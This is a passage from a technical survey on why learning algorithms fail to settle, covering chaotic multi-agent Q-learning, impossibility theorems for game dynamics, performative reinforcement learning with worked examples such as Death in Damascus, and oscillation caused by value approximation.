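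The same paper proposes a way to reduce unnecessary exploration. A coordinator starts at a temperature that guarantees convergence, then repeatedly lowers the temperature of the player with the most to gain from deviating, and stops once the policies no longer settle. In 500 random ring networks of 15 players, the procedure brought the policies closer to a Nash equilibrium. But the coordinator must be able to see and adjust all the learners, which competing companies would be unlikely to allow.

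*Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics in Random Networks*, a 2025 paper by Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, extends the analysis to networks whose links form at random. Here, too, many learners can converge reliably if the network is sparse enough.

### From cycles to chaos

A process is chaotic if paths that start close together move apart exponentially. When learning is chaotic, a tiny error in the initial Q-values makes long-run prediction impossible, even without randomness.

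Sato and Crutchfield found chaos in rock-paper-scissors with a small change to the payoffs. A win earns 1 and a loss −1, but a tie earns the first player ε₁ and the second ε₂. The game is zero-sum if ε₁ = −ε₂. When the learners never forget, so that the exploration term vanishes, some starting points lead to regular orbits and others to chaos, even in a zero-sum game. An attractor is a set of policies that the learners approach and then stay in. With slow forgetting and ε₁ = 0.5, the attractor was a limit cycle at ε₂ = 0.025 and chaotic at ε₂ = −0.365.

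A single softmax learner with three actions has only two independent gaps between its Q-values, and smooth motion in a plane cannot be chaotic. Two such learners have four gaps in total, which makes chaos possible. If the learners take large steps, chaos is possible with only two gaps. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports chaos in games between two players with two actions each.

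*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) tests whether such games are unusual by drawing the payoffs of two-player games at random, with 50 actions per player. It varies the correlation between the two players' payoffs and how quickly the learners forget past rewards. Faster forgetting has the same effect here as a higher temperature, because it keeps the accumulated scores small, which also keeps the differences between the actions' scores small.

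The policies usually settled when the game was close to zero-sum and the learners forgot quickly, and usually failed to settle when the payoffs were uncorrelated and the learners had long memories. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly converged to a fixed point, so a long fluctuation does not prove that learning will never settle.

Some of the attractors had so many dimensions that the policies' movement looked almost random. Galla and Farmer argue that this matters for other learning methods too, because a player could predict an opponent's next move from past play on a limit cycle, but doing the same for high-dimensional chaos would take an unrealistic amount of data. They conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any algorithm.

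Their simulations do not establish this, since all players used the same kind of rule. The rule also updated every action at every step, including actions whose probability had fallen as low as 10⁻⁷². Those actions could later become likely again, whereas an ordinary Q-learner would practically never retry them, so its policy might stop changing where the model predicts chaos.

### Many players and correlated payoffs

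In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) extend the random games to more than two players. They assume a very large number of actions and calculate the conditions under which learning reliably converges to a single fixed point. The range of these conditions shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows.

With three or more players, the learners can be chaotic over a range of positive temperatures even if the game is zero-sum. The theorem on zero-sum network games does not rule this out, because it requires the payoffs to split into two-player games. Without this requirement, the zero-sum condition barely restricts a three-player game. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has no choices and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs, and the first two players then learn exactly as before.

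Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, studied what happens when payoffs are positively correlated. For p players and a correlation c between any two players' payoffs, they find that the critical temperature, above which all starting points lead to the same equilibrium, is approximately

τ_crit ≈ (1 + c) · √(e(p − 1))

where e ≈ 2.718. The temperature is measured relative to the typical differences in reward between actions, which are small when opponents spread their choices over many actions. With 11 players, the formula gives about 5.2 for uncorrelated payoffs and 10.4 for identical payoffs. In a zero-sum game with 11 players, c is −0.1 and the result is about 4.7. As p increases, identical payoffs therefore require about twice the temperature of a zero-sum game.

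Chan and colleagues inferred this linear relationship from curves they computed numerically, and did not prove it. They also ran simulations with two players and 50 actions, three players and 12 actions, and five players and 4 actions. The results broadly agreed with the theory, though the theory tended to overestimate the critical temperature when payoffs were nearly uncorrelated.

Learners with common interests have a higher critical temperature, but they usually settle even below it, and where they started determines which of several equilibria they reach. When payoffs are negatively correlated, learners below the critical temperature tend to be chaotic. A designer who only needs the learners to stop changing can therefore use much less exploration in a cooperative game than the formula suggests, at the risk of a poor equilibrium.

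### Limits that apply to every learner

Some failures would remain even if we replaced Q-learning with a better rule. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) considers rules that change each player's policy smoothly and without randomness, based only on everyone's current policies and the player's own payoffs. Such rules are called "uncoupled" because they ignore the other players' payoffs. The paper proves that no such rule is guaranteed to converge to the Nash equilibrium in every game that has exactly one.

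The three-player ring shows why. When the third player mixes evenly, the first is indifferent between heads and tails. We could then change the other two players' payoffs to make the current policies, whatever they are, the game's only Nash equilibrium. A rule that always converges to equilibrium must keep the first player's policy fixed there. Because the first player's rule ignores the others' payoffs, it must also keep that policy fixed in the original game. Near the even mix, the first player can therefore respond only to the third player's deviation and cannot damp its own. The same holds for the other two. If the players respond to small deviations at all, a disturbance that travels around the ring grows, as it does for softmax learners when τ is zero.

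Softmax learners at a positive temperature avoid this because the exploration term moves an indifferent player back towards the even mix. The drawback is that they generally settle on a quantal response equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium, although the two coincide in the three-player game.

The theorem also allows for rules that converge in particular classes of games, and for convergent rules that use randomness or memory. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that players who randomise and remember a few rounds can reach equilibrium without knowing each other's payoffs. Shamma and Arslan (2005) obtained convergence in some previously unstable games by letting players respond to how fast their opponents' behaviour was changing. Under other uncoupled rules, based on regret, the frequencies of joint actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria, although the players' policies may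 never settle.

*An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) lets the learning rule use everyone's payoffs and assumes only that the players' next policies are a continuous, deterministic function of their current ones. In some games, every such rule fails to reach a Nash equilibrium from at least some starting points. The argument is topological. For example, the equilibria of some games form a closed ring. The space of all policies has no hole, so, roughly speaking, no continuous process can pull the whole space onto the ring.

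Such games are exceptional, since a tiny change to the payoffs can break the ring. The paper therefore adds a second theorem about approximate equilibria, at which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. For a non-negligible set of games, no continuous rule reaches these equilibria from every starting point if the permitted gain is small enough. Neither theorem shows that learning fails from most starting points, or that most games have this problem. Both are compatible with convergence at high temperatures, because a quantal response equilibrium may then be far from any Nash equilibrium.

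Both impossibility results apply to learning rules that remember only the current policies. A Q-learner that updates one action at a time remembers more, because different sets of Q-values can produce the same policy now and different policies later. The theorems don't directly cover such a learner, but nothing suggests that this accidental memory helps it reach equilibrium in general.

### When Q-values do not determine the policy

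In a game with several states, called a Markov game or stochastic game, even a player who knows the correct equilibrium Q-values may be unable to work out the equilibrium policy from them. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005) prove this in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* for games in which two players take turns.

In one such game, player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 chooses in state 2. The player whose turn it is can keep the turn, which leaves the game in the same state, or send it to the other player. The discount factor is 0.75.

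| State and choice | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 1 | 0 |
| State 1, send | 0 | 3 |
| State 2, keep | 3 | 1 |
| State 2, send | 0 | 0 |

No pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium. If player 2 always keeps the turn, player 1 does better by sending it, because it then collects 3 at every later step. If player 1 always sends, player 2 does better by sending, because it earns 3 whenever the turn comes back. But if player 2 always sends, player 1 does better by keeping, and if player 1 always keeps, player 2 does better by keeping.

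In the only stationary equilibrium (one in which policies do not change over time), player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. Each player's Q-values for its own two choices are then both 4. Any mixture of the two choices is therefore equally good for that player, so the Q-values don't determine which mixture keeps the other player indifferent.

Even both players' complete Q-tables do not determine the equilibrium policies. Suppose player 1 earns 0.25 instead of 0 for sending, and 3.25 instead of 3 when player 2 keeps. All eight equilibrium Q-values stay the same, but player 2 must now send with probability 1/2. Any method that derives the policies from the Q-values alone produces the same policies in both games, so it must be wrong in at least one.

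Zinkevich and colleagues therefore look for equilibria that change over time. A cyclic equilibrium is a sequence of policies that the players repeat for ever, such that no player can gain by deviating at any point. Value iteration, which calculates values by working backwards from the future, finds one for the original rewards. It repeats every five steps:

1. Both players would keep the turn.
2. Both would keep it again.
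3. Player 1 would keep it and player 2 would send it.
4. Both would send it.
5. Player 1 would send it and player 2 would keep it.

In this cycle, having the turn is worth between 5.2 and 6.8 to player 1 and between 4.3 and 4.7 to player 2, depending on the step. In the stationary equilibrium it is worth 4 to either player. Each choice in the cycle is optimal when the player makes it, unlike in the cycles of a learner that keeps responding to outdated values. But the players have to agree on where they are in the cycle. A Q-learner could represent the cycle only if its state included this position, and nothing in ordinary Q-learning makes independent learners synchronise. Zinkevich and colleagues found that value iteration reached cyclic equilibria in nearly all of the random Markov games they tested.

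### Decentralised learning in Markov games

Zero-sum Markov games avoid this problem. Once the players know the values of later states, each state becomes an ordinary zero-sum game over the current actions, and all equilibria of that game have the same value. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that replacing each state's value with the value of its current game is a contraction, so repeating this update converges. Littman's minimax-Q, from 1994, turns the update into a learning method, but each learner has to observe the other's actions.

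*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. Each learner sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and may not know that it has an opponent. It keeps Q-values for its own actions, which change quickly, and estimates of how much each state is worth, which change much more slowly. The game in each state therefore stays almost fixed for long enough that softmax learning can approach equilibrium there. The slow updates to the state values then approximate Shapley's contraction.

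The method also corrects for rarely chosen actions by dividing their step sizes by the probability of choosing them, and it lowers the temperature over time. If both players use it and keep visiting every state, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. If the opponent's policy settles for some other reason, the learner converges to a best response. Ordinary Q-learning has neither the separate timescales nor the step-size correction, so the guarantee of convergence to equilibrium does not apply to it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later bounded how much data a related method needs.

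Outside zero-sum games, changing policies more slowly can also help. In *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, Arslan and Yüksel (2017) have all players hold their policies fixed during long phases, apart from some exploration. Within a phase, each player therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process and can run standard Q-learning. At the end of the phase, a player whose policy is no longer a best response may switch to one, but sometimes randomly keeps its old policy so that the players don't keep switching simultaneously forever. The method converges to equilibrium in weakly acyclic games, where some sequence of best responses by one player at a time leads from any set of deterministic policies to an equilibrium. These games include teams with a common reward, but not the turn-taking game above, because its best responses only go in a circle.

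More recently, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) extended convergence guarantees beyond two players to networks of players whose payoffs add up to zero and separate into contributions from their neighbours. This structure makes having many players less of an obstacle to convergence, as it does in one-state games.

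## Retraining and redeploying in an environment that adapts

Instead of letting its cars learn on the road, a company that operates a fleet can release a fixed driving policy, wait until other drivers are used to it, record what happens and train the next policy on the recordings. The recorded habits stay fixed during training, so the company faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which Q-learning can solve. But drivers change their habits in response to each release, and the next policy is trained on those new habits, so the successive policies may fail to settle even if every round of training converges.

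### Stable and optimal policies

After each release, the company finds the policy that would earn the most in the environment created by that release, and releases that policy next. A policy is performatively stable if this step leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal policy earns the most when each policy is judged in the environment it produces.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning*, by Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, uses an example with one state and two actions to show that a stable policy can have a lower reward than another policy. If the policy takes the first action with probability θ, the reward is 0.5 − cθ for the first action and 0.5 + cθ for the second, for a small positive c. The only stable policy always takes the second action, and its expected reward is 0.5 per step. A policy that takes the first action a quarter of the time has an expected reward of 0.5 + c/8,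 because its occasional use of the first action raises the reward for the second.

The gap between the stable policy's reward and the best possible reward is much larger in Newcomb's problem. One round of retraining turns any released policy into two-boxing, which is stable but earns only 5 out of a possible 10.

### When retraining converges

The two concepts come from supervised learning, where a model predicts outcomes instead of choosing actions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

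The simplest case is a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and a model with parameter θ predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θX. The true probability is 0.5 + (μ + kθ)X, so the coin partly follows the prediction. Retraining on data collected under model θ gives the new parameter μ + kθ. If μ and k are both 0.2 and θ starts at 0, the next values of θ are 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and they approach the stable value of 0.25. The optimal value is 1/3, where the expected squared error is about 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable value. A prediction further from 0.5 makes the coin easier to predict, but retraining does not account for this because each data set contains only the coin's response to the previous model.

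In general, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

k · β / m < 1

Here k is the sensitivity, the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. β is the most the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the data or the model, and m is the loss's minimum curvature. Changing the model by one unit shifts the data by at most k, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most kβ. The model that minimizes the average loss then moves by at most kβ/m. If kβ/m is below 1, retraining is a contraction. This product resembles κL, since k measures how strongly the environment reacts to the model and β/m measures how strongly the learner responds to that reaction.

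No weaker condition on these three numbers would guarantee convergence. Suppose a model predicts a single number, its loss is half the squared error, and the outcome is always −k times the current prediction. Then β and m are both 1, and each retraining multiplies the prediction by −k. At k = 0.9 the predictions shrink towards 0, but at k = 1 a model that starts by predicting 1 alternates between 1 and −1 for ever.

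Retraining is also guaranteed to settle only if the loss has curvature. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is βyθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and deploying θ produces the outcome y = kθ, with β and k positive. Deploying a positive θ makes y positive, so retraining chooses −1, then 1, and keeps alternating however small k is. This matters for reinforcement learning because, in a one-state problem with a fixed environment, expected reward is linear in the action probabilities and so has no curvature either.

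Retraining can still converge when the condition fails. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records of 18,357 people, and simulated applicants changing three of their ten features to look less risky. Retraining converged within a few rounds at low sensitivity and diverged at high sensitivity. Only the run with a sensitivity of 0.01 met the condition. A variant that takes one gradient step per release also converged at low sensitivity, although no run met the stricter condition for that variant.

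### Adding curvature to reinforcement learning

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* adds the missing curvature with a penalty. It describes a policy by its occupancies d(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the learner takes action a in state s. The policy's expected reward is the sum of d(s, a) · r(s, a), and dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the probability of each action. After each release, the learner maximises

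Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a) − (λ/2) · Σ d(s, a)²

in the environment that the release produced. The penalty discourages the learner from concentrating on a few states and actions, and λ sets its strength.

The occupancies must also be consistent with the transitions, so the total for a state must equal its starting probability plus γ times the flow into it. If the transitions react to the policy, the set of possible occupancies changes each time a new policy is released. The proof for prediction does not apply directly because it assumes a fixed set of models. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* instead analyses the dual problem, which replaces the occupancies with one multiplier per state and has a fixed set of possible solutions.

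Suppose that a unit change in the occupancies changes the rewards by at most ε_r and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p, using Euclidean distances. With S states, the releases converge to a stable solution of the penalised problem if

λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5S · ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

At twice this penalty, with γ = 0.9, the theorem guarantees that the occupancies are within 0.01 of the stable ones after 31 rounds.

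A large enough λ therefore makes retraining converge at any sensitivity, but the rewards may then have almost no effect on the policy. With ten states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and fixed transitions, λ has to exceed about 76,000. If there are two actions and the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rewards change each occupancy by less than 0.0001, even though the occupancies add up to 10.

A variant that needs less computation takes one gradient step per release instead of solving the whole problem. Its guarantee also requires the transitions' sensitivity to the policy, ε_p, to be small, whatever the penalty. With ten states and γ = 0.9, ε_p must be below about 0.00000014.

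### Retraining in Death in Damascus

In Death in Damascus, suppose Death has fully adapted to the current release's probability of going to Damascus. Without a penalty, the next release always goes to the city that the current one chooses less often. Death follows, so the release after that always goes to the other city. The traveller switches between the cities forever and earns 0.

Now add a penalty of (W/2)(p′ − 1/2)² on the next release's probability p′. With one state and γ = 0, occupancies are simply action probabilities, so this is the same penalty as before with λ = W/2, apart from a constant. The next release maximises

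10(1 − p) · p′ + 10p · (1 − p′) − (W/2)(p′ − 1/2)²

and the solution, kept between 0 and 1, is

p′ = 1/2 + (10 − 20p)/W

Each round multiplies the distance from the even mix by −20/W, so the releases converge if W is above 20.

| Release | Damascus probability, W = 40 | Average reward | Damascus probability, W = 10 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 4.80 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 4.95 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
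| 3 | 0.525 | 4.99 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.488 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.506 | 5.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.497 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |

The weaker penalty only delays the flipping. At exactly W = 20, the releases would alternate between 0.6 and 0.4. The theorem in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* would require W to exceed 480 here, 24 times the actual threshold.

### What the penalty costs

The penalty costs nothing in the original problem because it favours the even mix, which is also the best policy. In the variant where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, the best policy goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3. If the current release goes there with probability a, the next one does so with probability

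a′ = 1/2 + (10 − 15a)/W

At W = 40, the policy settles on going to Aleppo with probability about 0.545 and earns about 6.45, compared with 6.67 for the best policy. A weaker penalty brings the policy closer to the best one, but the releases stop converging once W falls to 15. Just above W = 15, the policy goes to Aleppo with probability 0.583 and earns 6.56, so this penalty can't stabilise the best policy.

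A penalty on the distance from the previous release avoids this problem. The rule becomes a′ = a + (10 − 15a)/W, and the penalty is zero once the policy stops changing. At any W above 7.5, the releases converge to exactly 2/3. But this penalty fails in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, where the environment reinforces small deviations from uniform play. Limiting the size of each change there only slows the movement away from uniform play. A strong enough penalty on the distance from uniform play would still make the releases settle.

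The pull towards an even mix can also increase the reward. In Newcomb's problem, a learner retrained under a penalty with W = 40 one-boxes with probability 0.375 and earns 6.875, whereas a learner retrained without the penalty earns 5.

When the environment reacts weakly, all these differences are small. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for a suitable λ, the penalised stable policy earns nearly as much as the performatively optimal one. At low sensitivity, the bound on the shortfall is proportional to the 2/3 power of the sensitivity, so dividing the sensitivity by eight reduces the bound to a quarter. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) object that earlier methods all aim for a stable policy, and instead search directly for the optimal one.

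### Learning from the release's own data

In the calculations above, the learner knows exactly how the environment responded. A real company has only the data that its current release generates. If the release always goes to Damascus, the company cannot tell from those data that Aleppo has become safe.

The finite-sample theorem in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* therefore assumes overlap, meaning that the next solution uses any state-action pair at most B times as often as the current release does. If the release goes to Aleppo 10% of the time and the next solution always goes there, B must be at least 10. The releases reach a small neighbourhood of the stable solution with high probability if the penalty is twice the earlier one and each round has enough samples. The required number of samples grows with B² and with the inverse fourth power of the permitted error, so halving the error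 takes 16 times as much data.

The same problem arises when a prediction model determines which outcomes its owner sees. For instance, a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show that retraining only on the observed cases can undermine the convergence guarantee. They propose training against the worst case within a confidence interval for the missing outcomes. Data from earlier acceptances can narrow this interval over time, under an assumption about how strongly outcomes react to the model.

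*Performative Reinforcement Learning* tested retraining in a simulated grid world. The learner steered a figure towards a goal, and other agents could overrule its moves by accepting a penalty. Entering a dangerous square carried a penalty of 0.5, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 for other squares. The other agents chose their actions using softmax, so the softmax temperature determined how abruptly the environment reacted.

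With λ = 1, the releases did not settle when the other agents' temperature was 0.005. At a temperature of 0.1, they settled only if λ was large enough, and a larger λ made them settle sooner. When the learner had only sampled data, more trajectories per round brought it closer to the stable solution.

### When the environment adapts gradually

Users may need several rounds to get used to a new release. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, model this by letting each environment depend on the current release and on the previous environment. They compare three schedules:

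- Immediate retraining trains a new policy after every round.
- Delayed retraining keeps the same release for k rounds and uses data only from the last of them.
- Mixed retraining also waits k rounds but uses data from all of them, with v times as many samples from each round as from the one before.

Waiting lets the environment approach its long-run response, so the learner needs fewer retrainings, though possibly more rounds in total. If the environment depends much more on its past than on the current release, waiting also reduces the penalty that the theorems require.

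Mixing in older data reduces how many samples the learner must collect in any one round. If at most 90% of a difference between two environments carries over to the next round, v must exceed about 1.11. With v = 1.2 and many rounds between retrainings, the largest batch needs about a sixth as many samples as delayed retraining needs from its single round.

In simulations on a similar grid world, Rank and colleagues found that mixed retraining settled fastest, whether the other agent moved 50% or 15% of the way towards its new response each round. They averaged over 20 runs and waited three rounds between retrainings. They plotted the distance from the average of each run's last ten sets of occupancies, which shows how quickly a method settles but not how much reward the resulting policy earns.

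Waiting isn't always stabilising, as a gradual version of Death in Damascus shows. Suppose Death's probability of going to Damascus moves halfway towards the traveller's after each round, and the penalty is W = 10, which was too weak when Death adapted fully.

With immediate retraining, the distance between Death's probability and 1/2 halves every round, so the releases converge. If retraining is delayed to every second round, the distance grows by 25% per retraining and the releases diverge. If the learner trains on both rounds with v = 1.1, the distance eventually shrinks by about 36% per retraining.

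Early data stabilise learning here because they are collected while Death is still adjusting, so the next release overreacts less. This is consistent with Rank and colleagues' theorems, which give penalties that are sufficient for convergence but may be much larger than necessary.

Old data also matter when developers train language models on text from earlier models. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reviews work in which such training degrades the models, while fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise them. Real data help for a different reason here, since they do not depend on the model's output.

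### Several agents that retrain

If several companies retrain at once, each faces an environment that responds to all their releases. In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) study this in Markov potential games, which extend potential games to several states. They define a performatively stable equilibrium as a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone while the environment's response stays fixed. They prove that one exists if the rewards and transitions respond continuously to the policies, with bounded sensitivity.

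At such an equilibrium, a player may still gain from a deviation once the environment responds to it. For sensitivities ω_r in the rewards and ω_p in the transitions, this gain is at most

[ω_r + γ · ω_p · √S / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.001, the bound is about 0.29, on a scale where the highest possible value is 10.

One of their methods, independent policy gradient ascent, penalises the distance from the previous policy, like the second penalty in Death in Damascus. The theorem for this method guarantees that at least one release in the sequence is approximately stable, but not that the last one is. The remaining error depends on the sensitivity and does not vanish with more rounds.

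Another method, the independent natural policy gradient, multiplies each action's probability by an exponential function of its advantage over the policy's average. Sahitaj and colleagues derive a bound for it that does shrink to zero, as long as each player's probability of choosing a best action stays above some positive number c. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, which is a potential game with one player, small updates of this kind spiral away from uniform play. The probability of choosing the best action then gets closer and closer to zero at some points of the cycle, so no such c exists and the bound gives no guarantee.

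In their simulations, policies took longer to settle when the environment reacted more strongly. In a game where players had to keep their distance from one another, the environment replaced up to 15% of their actions. At that level, the policies reached a region of stable equilibria but could keep oscillating within it. As in the grid worlds, the researchers programmed the environment's reactions, so these findings come only from simulation.

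Full retraining can also converge with several players. For reinforcement learning, Sahitaj and colleagues prove this only when the players' actions do not affect the transitions and the penalty is large enough. For prediction, *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a condition that reduces to kβ/m < 1 for a single player.

### Mixtures when no single policy is stable

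All these guarantees require a limit on how strongly the environment reacts. To avoid this requirement, Mandal considers mixtures of policies. Before each episode, the learner draws one policy at random from a collection, and the environment responds to that policy. A mixture is globally stable if no fixed policy would earn more on average across the resulting environments.

No single policy is stable against the abrupt version of Death, who goes to Damascus whenever the traveller's probability of going there is at least 1/2, and to Aleppo otherwise. But if the traveller chooses with equal chance between a policy that goes to Damascus with probability 0.5 and one that goes there with probability 0.49, Death is in each city half the time. The traveller then earns 4.95 on average, whereas any fixed policy would earn 5 in the same environments. This gap of 0.05 shrinks as the second probability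 approaches 0.5. The mixture is therefore nearly stable, although the traveller's policy keeps changing.

According to Mandal, Farina and Perdomo proved in 2026 that learners in performative prediction can find stable mixtures no matter how abruptly the data react. Mandal shows that this is no longer true in reinforcement learning once the transitions react to the policy.

The counterexample has several stages, and the learner earns a reward only if it survives all of them. A simple case has two stages, two possible environments and two actions, where the action that is safe in one environment is fatal in the other. The learner always faces the environment in which it is less likely to survive under its current policy.

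A learner that mixes evenly at both stages survives with probability 1/4 in either environment. Suppose both environments occur equally often, for instance because the learner alternates between policies on either side of the even mix. If the learner always chooses the same action at one stage, its average survival probability stays at about 1/4. If it always chooses that action at both stages, it is certain to survive in one environment and fail in the other, which raises the average to 1/2.

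Mandal calls a mixture locally stable if it passes a weaker test that weights improvements in each state by how often the deployed policies visit it. The even mix in the example passes this test but is not globally stable. A method that raises each action's probability exponentially with its Q-value, weighted by how often the policy visits the state, always approaches local stability. After T releases, the mixture formed by picking one of the released policies at random falls short of local stability by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T, even if the environment reacts discontinuously. The result extends to several players.

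For global stability, Mandal assumes that the transition probabilities always stay within ε_P of those in some reference environment. The unweighted method then reduces the gap to at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³, plus a term that vanishes over time. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.001, the remaining gap could be as large as 0.9, where the highest possible value is 10.

Mandal describes a remaining gap of this kind as unavoidable for a learner that sees only its own trajectories, but the theorem behind this claim covers only learners with limited data. In its example, the environment rewards one hidden action out of K, but only while the learner chooses it less than half the time. The lower bound holds only up to K/(24ε_P²) trajectories, or about 8,300 for K = 20 and ε_P = 0.01, so it does not rule out a smaller gap with more data.

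## Telling environmental reaction from approximation error

A policy can oscillate even in an ordinary Markov decision process, where the environment doesn't react to it, if the learner approximates its Q-values. The policy then determines which states the approximation fits well, and the fitted values determine the next policy. The two causes of oscillation need different remedies. A larger network may reduce approximation error, but the traveller in Death in Damascus already stores a separate value for each city and still can't settle.

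### When different states share a value

Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, build three examples around a single choice between left and right. Going left leads through states B and D, and going right leads through C and E. The environment is deterministic and rewards are not discounted. Left always brings a total reward of 0, and right always brings 2. But the learner uses state aggregation, a simple form of approximation, and keeps one shared value for B and E and another for C and D.

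In the first example, the true values are 0 for B, 1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E. A learner that always goes left visits only B and D and fits their values exactly. Because C shares its value with D, going right appears to be worth 1 and going left 0, so the learner switches. It then fits C and E exactly. Because B shares its value with E, going left appears to be worth 3 and going right 2, so the learner switches back.

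If the learner goes right with probability p, the best fit gives each pair of states the average of their true values, weighted by how often the learner visits them. Going left then appears to be worth 3p, and going right 1 + p. Young and Sutton get two other outcomes by changing only the order of the rewards along the two paths.

| Left appears worth | Right appears worth | What a greedy learner does | Reactive problem with the same pattern |
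|---|---|---|---|
| 3p | 1 + p | Switches forever | Death in Damascus |
| −p | 3p − 1 | Stays left or stays right, depending on the start | Coordination game |
| 3p | 3p − 1 | Always ends up going left, the worse policy | Newcomb's problem |

In the last row, both apparent values rise with p, but the value of left is always 1 higher, just as the value of two-boxing is always 5 higher. A plot of the learner's Q-values and policy could therefore look much the same in both kinds of environment. But the rewards differ, because the even mix is the best policy in Death in Damascus, while in the first row it earns 1 and always going right earns 2.

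Checking the learner's predictions against its own data would not reveal the problem either, because a learner that always goes left correctly predicts the value of every state it visits. It is wrong only about the states it doesn't visit, and it needs the values of those states to judge whether going left is best.

Young and Sutton ran Q-learning with ε = 0.05 on all three examples, 30 times each. It oscillated in the first example and settled at one of two points in the second, depending on the run. In the third, it moved towards the better policy but consistently ended at the worse one. They then trained small neural networks on versions of the examples without shared states, in which the states' inputs lay along a line. Networks with four hidden units learned good policies in every example. Networks with two hidden units oscillated in the first example but eventually found the better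 policy in the second. In the third, they usually settled on the worse policy, although 7 of the 30 runs oscillated.

### Chattering

A policy "chatters" if it keeps flipping while the learner's parameters stay close to one point or even converge to it. Some researchers also use the word for parameters that keep jittering.

According to Young and Sutton, Geoffrey Gordon first observed in 1996 that SARSA with epsilon-greedy action selection can oscillate indefinitely. In his example, the learner chooses between an upper and a lower path, which later bring rewards of 2 and 1. The states in the middle of the two paths share one value, and both initial choices take their Q-values from it, so the learner has no lasting reason to prefer the upper path. Gopalan and Thoppe conjecture that with shrinking step sizes, all three parameters (the shared value and the two initial Q-values) converge to the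 same number, which lies between 1 + ε and 2 − ε and varies from run to run. The policy may still flip because the two choices end up tied.

De Farias and Van Roy showed in 2000 that approximate value iteration, which repeatedly computes new targets and fits the approximation to them, may have no fixed point. About a decade later, Dimitri Bertsekas argued that oscillation is a general property of methods that alternate between evaluating a policy approximately and making it greedy. By then Gordon had proved that SARSA's parameters stay within a bounded region, but he did not show how good the policies in that region are, a question Richard Sutton had listed as an open problem in 1999.

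### Three outcomes from one starting point

Gopalan and Thoppe's main example shows that the policies can be poor. It has two states, two actions and γ = 0.9. The learner computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of two fixed features. The first feature is the optimal Q-function, so the weights (1, 0) represent it exactly.

They trained a linear version of DQN, a Q-learning method that uses a replay buffer and updates its targets only periodically. Three runs started from the same weights, which gave a near-optimal policy. One run converged to the optimal policy, one converged to a worse policy, and one eventually oscillated between two other policies. The paper's rewards and transition probabilities imply that the optimal policy is worth about 2.58 from the first state. The policy in the second run is worth 0.39, and the two policies in the third are worth −1.3 and −2.4. More training would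 not have fixed the second and third runs, and the learner could already represent the correct Q-function.

To explain these outcomes, Gopalan and Thoppe divide the plane of possible weights into "greedy regions", one for each deterministic policy. Within a region the greedy policy doesn't change, so the average update is a linear function of the weights and leads towards a single point, the region's landmark. If the landmark lies in its own region, the learner can settle there. If it lies elsewhere, the learner leaves the region before reaching it, and the average update then leads towards a different landmark.

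In this example, two of the four landmarks lie in their own regions, including the optimal one at (1, 0). In the other two regions, updates near the shared border push the weights towards it from both sides. The weights then slide along the border, as in Death in Damascus, and approach a fixed point on it while the policy keeps flipping. Randomness in the early updates determines which of the three outcomes a run reaches.

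In a second example, the learner settles at the same point wherever it starts, and that point corresponds to the worst of the four deterministic policies. A full table avoids this problem in a fixed environment because the learner can correct each Q-value without changing the others.

### When a resting point exists

A learner with few parameters usually can't satisfy the Bellman optimality equation in every state. It can only hope to reach parameters at which its average update is zero. For a linear learner with features φ(s, a), this condition is the projected Bellman equation:

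E[ φ(s, a) · (r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)) ] = 0

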